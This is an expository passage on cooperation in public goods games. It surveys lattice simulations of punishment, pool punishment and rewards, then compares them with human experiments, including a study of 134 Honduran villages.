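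On a grid, punishers can displace second-order free-riders, the cooperators who don't punish, without mutations. *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) follows one run at r = 4.4 with f = c = 0.1. Defectors were in the majority after 10 steps and cooperators after 100. By step 500, cooperators and punishers occupied separate areas with defectors in between, so each group competed with the defectors and not directly with the other. Punishers did better because their fines weakened the defectors along the border. They took over the ground that cooperators lost, and by step 2,000 no cooperators remained.

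Comparing payoffs at a border, as in the game without punishment, gives an estimate of how large the fine f must be. A punisher on a straight border meets defectors seven times over its five groups, and the defector opposite meets punishers seven times. At r = 2 and c = 0.1, the punisher earns more if f exceeds 0.44. A punisher at the corner of a large block meets defectors twelve times, while the defector next to it meets punishers only five times, so the punisher earns more only if f exceeds 1.68. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, found the actual switch at f = 0.978, between these two thresholds.

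Simulations at K = 0.5, with payoffs from all five groups, gave these phases:

| r | Without punishment | As the fine rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | full defection | jump to all punishers at f ≈ 0.98 (for c = 0.1) |
| 3.5 | full defection | defectors and punishers coexist, then all punishers; a direct jump if c > 0.51 |
| 3.8 | cooperators and defectors | jump to defectors and punishers, then all punishers from f ≈ 0.326 (for c = 0.1) |

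The entries for r = 3.5 come from *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010). Those for r = 3.8 come from *Punish, but not too hard*, in which Helbing and colleagues added punishing cooperators as the only extra strategy and found that defectors and punishers coexisted only for c below about 0.65.

When a high fine eliminates the defectors early, some second-order free-riders (cooperators who don't punish) may remain. They then earn the same as punishers, so the shares of the two strategies drift at random, as in the voter model, and simulations of 160,000 players needed up to 10 million steps to finish. Rare random switches between strategies greatly speed this up. Even one switch per million updates creates a few defectors, who spread among the free-riders but not among the punishers, so the punishers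 can then spread. At about one switch per hundred updates, however, the population behaves as if it were well mixed, and defectors take over almost completely.

Cooperators, defectors and punishers can coexist again when punishing greatly reduces the punisher's payoff. Szolnoki and colleagues set r = 2 and subtracted the full 0.8 from a punisher's payoff for each act of punishment, instead of dividing it by four. Punishers and defectors then lost so much where they met that cooperators did better there and formed a layer one player thick between them. Cooperators spread from this layer among the punishers, and defectors broke through wherever cooperators gathered. All three strategies coexisted for fines between 1.48 and 2.10 per punisher, and only punishers remained above that range.

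Defectors can punish too. At r = 3.8, Helbing and colleagues found that these hypocritical punishers raise cooperation at moderate fines if punishing costs less than about 0.095. At high fines they mostly hurt each other and die out, and the population returns to the mixture it would have without punishment.

### A common fund

Societies also punish through institutions such as the police, which people pay for whether or not anybody breaks the rules. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) models this with fund punishers. A defector loses f in each group that contains at least one fund punisher, and a fund punisher pays a fee c in each of its five groups. A cooperator therefore earns 5c more than a fund punisher in the same position. Cooperators invade the punishers, defectors invade the cooperators, and punishers invade the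 defectors, so the population can cycle as it does with loners.

At r = 2.0 and a fee of 0.01, as the fine rises, the grid goes from full defection to a mixture of defectors and punishers, then to punishers alone, and finally to a cycle of defectors, punishers and cooperators that persists however high the fine. Within the cycle, a higher fine reduces the share of punishers, because weaker defectors let more cooperators survive and displace the punishers.

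At r = 3.5 and a fee of 0.4, the cycle starts only above a fine of about 1.30. Just below that value, the swings grow until one strategy disappears. Punishers take over if cooperators disappear first, and defectors take over if punishers do, so the same settings can lead to a population of all punishers or all defectors. At r = 3.8, a high enough fee drives out the punishers and leaves the usual mixture of cooperators and defectors.

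Small grids are especially misleading here. At r = 2.0, with a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a random start on a 390 × 390 grid left only punishers within 1,000 steps. But when Szolnoki and colleagues started the same grid from large uniform blocks, all three strategies survived in a cycle, which replaced the punishers when the two patterns met. A random start reliably gives the correct phase only on grids with sides of more than 1,500 players.

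When Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó let individual and fund punishers compete, individual punishers won in most of the range, even when punishing several defectors cost them more than the fee fund punishers pay. Fund punishers survived only if individual punishment was cheap and mild and the fee was low, at most about 0.025 at r = 3.8. In part of the range for r = 2, competition between the two kinds of punisher let defectors take over the whole grid.

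The fund works much better if it also fines cooperators who do not support it. In Perc (2012), *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, punishers pay a fee of 1, defectors pay a fine and non-punishing cooperators pay a set fraction of that fine, regardless of their position on the grid. Punishers therefore earn more than cooperators in the same position exactly when the cooperators' fine exceeds the fee. In the simulations, punishers abruptly replaced cooperators as the fine reached 1.0 if cooperators paid all of it, and 2.0 if they paid half. At r = 4.0 with the half fine, runs at 1.99 and 2.01 looked alike after 100 steps, but punishers eventually died out in the first and cooperators in the second.

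Above the switch, contributions persisted below r = 3.74, the lower threshold without punishment. With a high enough fine, punishers took over the entire grid. Perc also tracked the fund's finances, counting each fine as an expense. The fund could cover its costs only once the second-order free-riders were gone, though under some conditions it could do so with defectors on up to half of the grid.

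### Rewards

A player can also pay to reward cooperators instead of fining defectors. Szolnoki and Perc found that moderate rewards eliminate defectors at r = 2.0. When rewarding cost 0.01, however, defectors came back once the reward passed 0.775. Larger rewards also benefit cooperators who don't reward others, and these cooperators spread among the rewarders until defectors can exploit them. The resulting three-way cycle ended at a reward of about 0.873, beyond which cooperators and rewarders coexisted without defectors. At r = 3.5 the cycle occurred over a wider range of rewards, and defectors reached about 19% of the population.

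Rewarding remains expensive after it has succeeded. Punishers stop paying once there is nobody to punish, but rewarders pay more as cooperation spreads.

### When one behaviour still wins

Most of these outcomes follow from what the third strategy earns after defectors have disappeared. Individual punishers then earn as much as cooperators and resist new defectors better. If the fine is high enough, everybody on the grid ends up contributing, even at r = 2. Perc's fund has the same effect because those who refuse to support it lose more than the fee.

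Loners and ordinary fund punishers earn less than cooperators, so cooperators replace them when defectors are scarce. If r is too low for cooperators to resist defectors on their own, defectors then return and the cycle continues. With high rewards, cooperators and rewarders coexist, so the population keeps both strategies even though every player pays into the pot.

On the grid, the population still reaches full defection when r is below the usual lower threshold and the fine or reward is too small relative to its cost. Loners prevent this because even a small fixed income is better than the nothing that defectors earn among themselves.

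## Experiments with people: do real groups imitate, and do they order?

In most simulations, players copy one another for thousands of rounds, until the population becomes uniform or settles into a mixture. People in a laboratory play for about ten rounds, can give any part of their money, and may have motives that are not in the payoff formulas. Their contributions usually stay between the two ordered phases, full cooperation and full defection, and copying better-paid players explains only part of how the contributions change.

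### The standard laboratory result

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) uses a common design. Groups of four play several rounds, and in each round every member gets 20 units of money and decides how many to put into the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, so each unit returns 0.4 to its giver. Other experimenters double the pot, as in the online games analysed in *The Collective Benefits of Feeling Good and Letting Go*, where each member of a group of four had 40 cents and chose how much to contribute.

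Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 public goods games from 129 studies with 17,940 participants. Average contributions began at 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, a rate that would bring them to about 27% in round ten.

Cooperation falls, as the models predict when r is below G, but more slowly. In a large well-mixed population of imitators with r = 1.6, G = 4 and K = 0.5, cooperation would fall from 49% to below 1% in nine revisions per player. Ten rounds are too few to show whether people would eventually reach full defection. According to *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020), cooperation in repeated anonymous games rarely disappears completely.

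People do not jump to full cooperation above r = G either. Burton-Chellew and West also found ten games of this kind, with 255 participants, in which contributions started at 66% and changed slowly.

The value of r seems to affect people's first decision less than their later ones. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that a higher return did not significantly raise contributions when people decided only once. But over repeated rounds, contributions fell more slowly when the return was higher.

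### Punishment and differences between societies

Groups come closest to full cooperation when members can punish one another. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let players see each member's contribution and then pay to reduce that member's earnings. In groups with fixed membership, contributions rose towards the full endowment with punishment and fell to a low level without it.

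On the grid, fines lower defectors' payoffs, so fewer neighbours copy them. In the laboratory, people contribute more after being fined or when they expect a fine, and this does not require punishers to earn more than others.

*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* attributes the difference to people no longer responding to signals that don't affect their earnings. But Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, achieved high cooperation over many rounds with only a message appealing to players' goodwill.

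Results also vary between societies. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with students in 16 cities. Average contributions ranged from about a quarter to a little over half of the endowment without punishment, and from under 30% in Athens to 90% in Boston with it. In some cities many low contributors punished high contributors, perhaps in revenge, and there the option to punish did little to increase cooperation.

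### What players on a grid copied

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) studied how people revise their strategies by having students play a game as simulated players do. They divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined. In each of 25 rounds, every student played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, choosing either to cooperate with all of them or to defect against all of them. Cooperating cost 10 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 30 cents. After each round, students saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten they changed every round.

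Cooperation began at about 70% in both versions and then declined, with no significant difference between them. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

The students' revisions had three features:

- **Copying the best.** At first, 62% of choices matched the action of the best-paid player in the neighbourhood, counting the student's own. The remaining 38% shrank by about 4% of its size per round.
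- **Sensitivity to payoffs.** The chance of switching rose with the lead of the best-paid neighbour who had chosen the other action. The Fermi rule fitted with a selection intensity of 1.20, which is 1/K, so K was about 0.83.
- **Spontaneous switching.** Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours still switched in 28% of 45 cases, and defectors with four defecting neighbours switched in 25% of 1,400 cases.

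These values suggest that people are far noisier than simulated players. If payoffs in the fit are in euros, K was about twice the 40 cents it cost to cooperate with four neighbours. In standard simulations on the square grid, K is a tenth of the cost of cooperating. Simulated players would be as noisy as the students at a K of about 10, the value at which the mixed phase disappeared in Javarone and Battiston's simulations. The comparison is rough because the games differ and the students' fit uses the best-paid neighbour instead of a random one.

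Spontaneous switching is an even larger departure. Simulations often leave it out or set it at 1% or less. Switching removes the absorbing states, and at a rate of 25% it keeps the population far from them. With random switching at μ = 0.25, the equation for a well-mixed population has a stable mixture with 32% cooperators at r = 2, G = 5 and K = 0.5.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found much less evidence of imitation. Defection was almost always the best-paid action in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected, whatever their reason, appeared to be copying the best-paid neighbour. When they shuffled the neighbourhoods at random, which made real imitation impossible, apparent imitation was only slightly less frequent. The difference was statistically significant, so some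 imitation probably took place.

They also found a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, but students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. Comparing payoffs does not by itself describe this pattern, because the response depends on the player's own last move. In simulations with the rules fitted to the students, a fixed grid did not raise cooperation, even in much larger populations.

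*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* compares human subjects with simulated players on a 13 × 13 grid who faced the same payoffs and copied their best-paid neighbour. Depending on the starting state, the simulations ended with no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, whereas the human subjects did not order and cooperated at a level that no simulation ended at.

Reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked for them, may describe people better. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) tested several ways players might adjust their conditional behaviour. Only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental outcomes, with or without random changes.

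### When a fixed network did help

The payoffs may partly explain why the grid did not help the students. Theorists had derived a condition for one kind of revision, in which neighbours compete to fill an empty place. Cooperation spreads if the benefit to each neighbour, divided by the cost per neighbour, exceeds the number of neighbours. The students each had four neighbours, but their ratio was only 3.

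Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours. Cooperation stayed high when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. It decayed when the ratio was equal or lower, and also when the experimenters kept reshuffling the players.

The Fermi rule leads to the same conclusion about the students' game. Their payoffs correspond to a public goods game in groups of two with r = 1.5, while simulated cooperators on a large square grid need an r of about 1.96 when copying is fairly exact. The 4 × 4 experiment was therefore a weak test of network reciprocity, but it is still good evidence of how people revise their choices.

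Rand and colleagues found that fixed neighbours can sustain cooperation, but this does not show that people copied successful neighbours. Players who reward cooperative neighbours and withdraw from uncooperative ones could also benefit from a stable network.

### Learning from one's own earnings

A player can learn to give less without copying anyone, by noticing that giving less pays more. Burton-Chellew, West and others call this payoff-based learning. Over time it moves players towards the choice a best replier would make at once.

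Such learning is easier when a player's own choice accounts for more of the variation in the player's earnings. Burton-Chellew and West measure this influence as

i = (1 − r/G) / [(1 − r/G) + (r/G)(G − 1)]

for r below G. The numerator is the most a player can lose by giving everything, per unit of endowment, and the second term of the denominator is the most the others can add. For four players and r = 1.6, the influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. It falls as the group grows or as r/G approaches 1.

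They tested the idea on 216 people who did not know that they were playing a public goods game. Each participant could put up to 20 coins per round into a virtual "black box", which returned an amount that depended partly on what seemed to be chance. In fact, the chance component came from other players' coins. Over 16 rounds, the results depended on the influence:

| Group size | Return per unit (r/G) | Influence | What contributions did |
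|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | ended just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | ended just over 50% |

People who did not know they were playing with others still showed the usual decline in contributions, at least where learning was easy. In later experiments, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* found that people learned even in groups of 12 and at a return of 0.8, so learning may just take longer in the harder settings.

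Influence was also a better predictor of how fast contributions fell across the 237 published games than explanations based on fairness or generosity. This evidence comes from treatment averages, not individual decisions, so it cannot show that every player learned this way.

The same data show some sign of imitation. When experimenters showed players what their groupmates earned, contributions fell faster and influence mattered less. Whoever gives least in a group always earns most, and displaying earnings makes this obvious. *A preference to learn from successful rather than common behaviours in human social dilemmas* (Burton-Chellew and D'Amico, 2021) reports a related experiment. People may therefore imitate the successful more than they follow the majority when they can see others' payoffs, but many experiments do not show payoffs.

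### Separating payoffs from social information

In an ordinary game, the others' contributions and one's own earnings rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which of them players respond to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two with 616 participants in Lausanne, who played nine rounds in 154 fixed groups. The groups differed only in what members saw after each round:

| Information after each round | Change in contributions per round |
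|---|---|
| nothing | about −1.0 points |
| groupmates' contributions | −1.9 points |
| own earnings | −3.6 points |
| both | about −3.4 points |

Contributions dropped from 49% to 18% when players saw only earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only social information. The difference between seeing contributions and seeing nothing was not statistically significant. Showing earnings in addition to contributions nearly doubled the rate of decline, even though anybody who understands the game can work out their earnings from the contributions.

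Before the main game, each participant also played one round with three computers that chose at random. Giving in that round could not help anyone, yet 82% gave something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. In a second round with computers after the main game, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the information players had seen. Only 25% correctly answered that the income-maximising contribution in a one-round game does not depend on what others give.

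Participants never saw what their groupmates earned, so the experiment does not test imitation of successful players. It shows that contributions can fall at the usual speed without such imitation.

### Conditional cooperation and the dispute over confusion

The rival explanation is conditional cooperation. On this account, many people understand the game and will give if others do, but they give only as much as they expect others to give, or slightly less. Once they meet free-riders, they expect less from others, and contributions fall.

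Conditional cooperators resemble conformists, but conformists enlarge the majority and so drive the population towards one strategy. If conditional cooperators all give exactly the group's average, the average doesn't change. If they give slightly less, contributions slowly decline from any starting level, and nothing pushes the group up to full cooperation.

*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015), by Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, reports that conditional cooperation disappeared when experimenters made the consequences of giving clearer. The main reply is *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), by Wang, Li and colleagues. Participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could play, and by the researchers' measure only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood the game. The researchers attribute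 contributions among humans to social preferences, and giving to computers mainly to social norms.

Two letters disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of the participants in one of the two experiments still failed the question that Burton-Chellew and colleagues had used. They also cited a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% answered a question similar to Wang's incorrectly, even after a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that without a comparison group given the older, shorter instructions, nobody can tell whether the quiz reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues answered both letters, arguing in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead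 of using it to explain cooperation.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Wang's question is what the best response would be to a given total contribution from the others. The older question is whether the best response depends on the others at all. A person could answer Wang's question correctly and still believe that giving more would persuade others to give more in the same round.

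Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, ran a more direct test by telling some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income. Contributions did not change significantly. This is evidence against the idea that people keep giving simply because they lack information, although they may learn less from instructions than from repeated losses. Some people probably give by mistake and others on purpose, and the average decline in contributions does not show the proportion of each.

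### The Honduran villages

The largest of these experiments with a fixed design took place outside the laboratory, in 134 villages in western Honduras. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports public goods games that 2,591 adults played there between June 2022 and June 2023. The researchers had already mapped the friendships and hostile relationships in each village. They invited 40 randomly chosen residents per village and formed groups from the 15 to 20 who took part.

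The game worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned players at random to groups of five, which stayed together for ten rounds. Players did not know who was in their group or how many rounds there would be.
2. In every round each player received 12 lempiras and privately chose how many to contribute.
3. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so r was 2 and each lempira returned 0.4 to its giver.
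4. Players then saw the group's result and their own earnings.

The stakes were high for the area. Rural cash incomes are about 50 lempiras a day, and players took home between 98 and 290.

Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or from roughly 58% to 50% of the endowment. The decline was less than one percentage point per round, much slower than in the typical laboratory game. The number of players who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything stayed between 218 and 237. At the end, more than four in five players still gave only part of their endowment.

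### Two paths

The spread of contributions grew even as the average fell. After round three, the distribution had two peaks, one at or below 6 lempiras and one above. Papamichalis and colleagues describe this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats each contribution as a noisy sign of an underlying state. They estimate that contributions average 4.09 lempiras in the low state and 9.05 in the high state. From one round to the next, a player in the high state stays there with probability 97.4%, and a player in the low state with probability 99.1%. Players in the high state are therefore about three times as likely to switch as players in the low state, but both switches are rare.

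Simple counts show more movement. Of the 1,527 players who began high, 31% ended low, and of the 1,064 who began low, 18% ended high. The two paths also overlap. When the researchers grouped complete ten-round histories by similarity, two clusters fitted best, but their separation score was only 0.36, where the maximum is 1.

On average, players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras raised their next contribution, and players who gave more lowered theirs. The paper calls this value a tipping point, but contributions would move away from a tipping point, not towards it. The result is therefore less like a phase transition than the term suggests. Ordinary fluctuation would have the same effect, since a person who gives an unusually large amount in one round tends to give less in the next.

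The other result is a critical mass. A village had an even chance of finishing high when about 60% of its players started above 5.75 lempiras, and its chances rose steeply with that share. But the head counts give a similar figure without any tipping point. If 69% of high starters and 18% of low starters ended high in every village, half of a village's players would end high when about 62% started high. At those rates, a village that started with a share of high players 10 percentage points above another's would end only 5 points above it, so the villages would become more alike.

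How strongly players follow their groups is also uncertain. In one regression, the other members' average contribution in the previous round had no detectable effect on a player's contribution. In the analysis Papamichalis and colleagues prefer, players contributed 1.008 lempiras more for every extra lempira in that average. To estimate the causal effect, this analysis uses the others' average from two rounds earlier and assumes that it affects the player only through the more recent average. The assumption fails if players had already reacted to the older average and tend to repeat their past choices.

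The paper's theory does not fit well with such a strong peer effect. In its equations, players enjoy giving, which draws everybody towards one level, but they dislike giving the same as their group did in the last round. If this dislike is strong enough, the population splits in two. But the estimate of 1.008 implies that players follow their group almost exactly.

Personal characteristics had modest effects. Men gave about 0.57 lempiras more per round than women, and each additional friend in the village was associated with giving 0.03 more. The researchers suggest starting cooperation through well-connected people, but the experiment did not test this, and ten extra friends were associated with giving only 0.3 lempiras more out of 12.

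### The imitation model fitted to the villages

Papamichalis and colleagues then fitted an imitation model with two strategies, high and low. At each step, the model picks one player to be copied, and that player's strategy replaces the strategy of another player picked at random. A high player's weight for being copied is e^(k(1 + d)), and a low player's is e^k. The parameter d sets which strategy is favoured, and k sets how strongly.

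The best fit was d = −0.51 and k = 0.50, so a high player is about 0.77 times as likely to be copied as a low one. The negative sign is what payoff-driven imitation would produce, since low contributors out-earn their groupmates. The fit itself is uneven:

| From first to last round | Observed | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| High stays high | 69% | 64% |
| High falls to low | 31% | 36% |
| Low rises to high | 18% | 35% |
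| Low stays low | 82% | 65% |

The model gives low contributors almost twice the observed chance of rising, so it fails to reproduce much of the persistence that makes the two paths last. The researchers call the calibration "illustrative (not causal)" and suggest that thresholds, reputation or differences between people keep low contributors from rising.

The players could not have followed the model literally, because they saw their group's result but not what each member earned, so they could not identify a successful individual to copy. The fit is also weak evidence for any particular mechanism, since it uses two parameters to roughly match four percentages, only two of which are independent.

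### How the split differs from an ordered phase

The Honduran paths resemble bistability in that the start predicts the end. In the models, this happens because identical players react to one another, so enough cooperators lead the rest to cooperate. In Honduras, it may happen because people differ, and someone who is generous by temperament starts high and stays high whatever the group does. Most of the unexplained variation was between individuals and little was between villages, which fits this explanation better than villages being locked into different states.

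The end states also differ from the model's. In the two Honduran states, contributions are about a third and about three quarters of the endowment, and both states occur within the same villages, whereas an ordered phase leaves only one strategy. Payoff-driven imitation in fixed groups of five, where players can compare themselves only with one another, would lead to full defection at any r, but half the players still gave at least 6 lempiras in the last round.

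Ten rounds are too few to show the long-run outcome, so it has to be extrapolated. If the round-to-round rates stayed constant, the population would settle into a mixture with about a quarter of players in the high state. The fitted imitation model would instead almost certainly end with everybody low, because it allows no spontaneous changes and favours low players at every step.

All 134 villages played in groups of five with r = 2. The models predict different phases at different values of the synergy factor r, but the data cover only one value, so they cannot show whether the two paths would merge, move apart or disappear at another.
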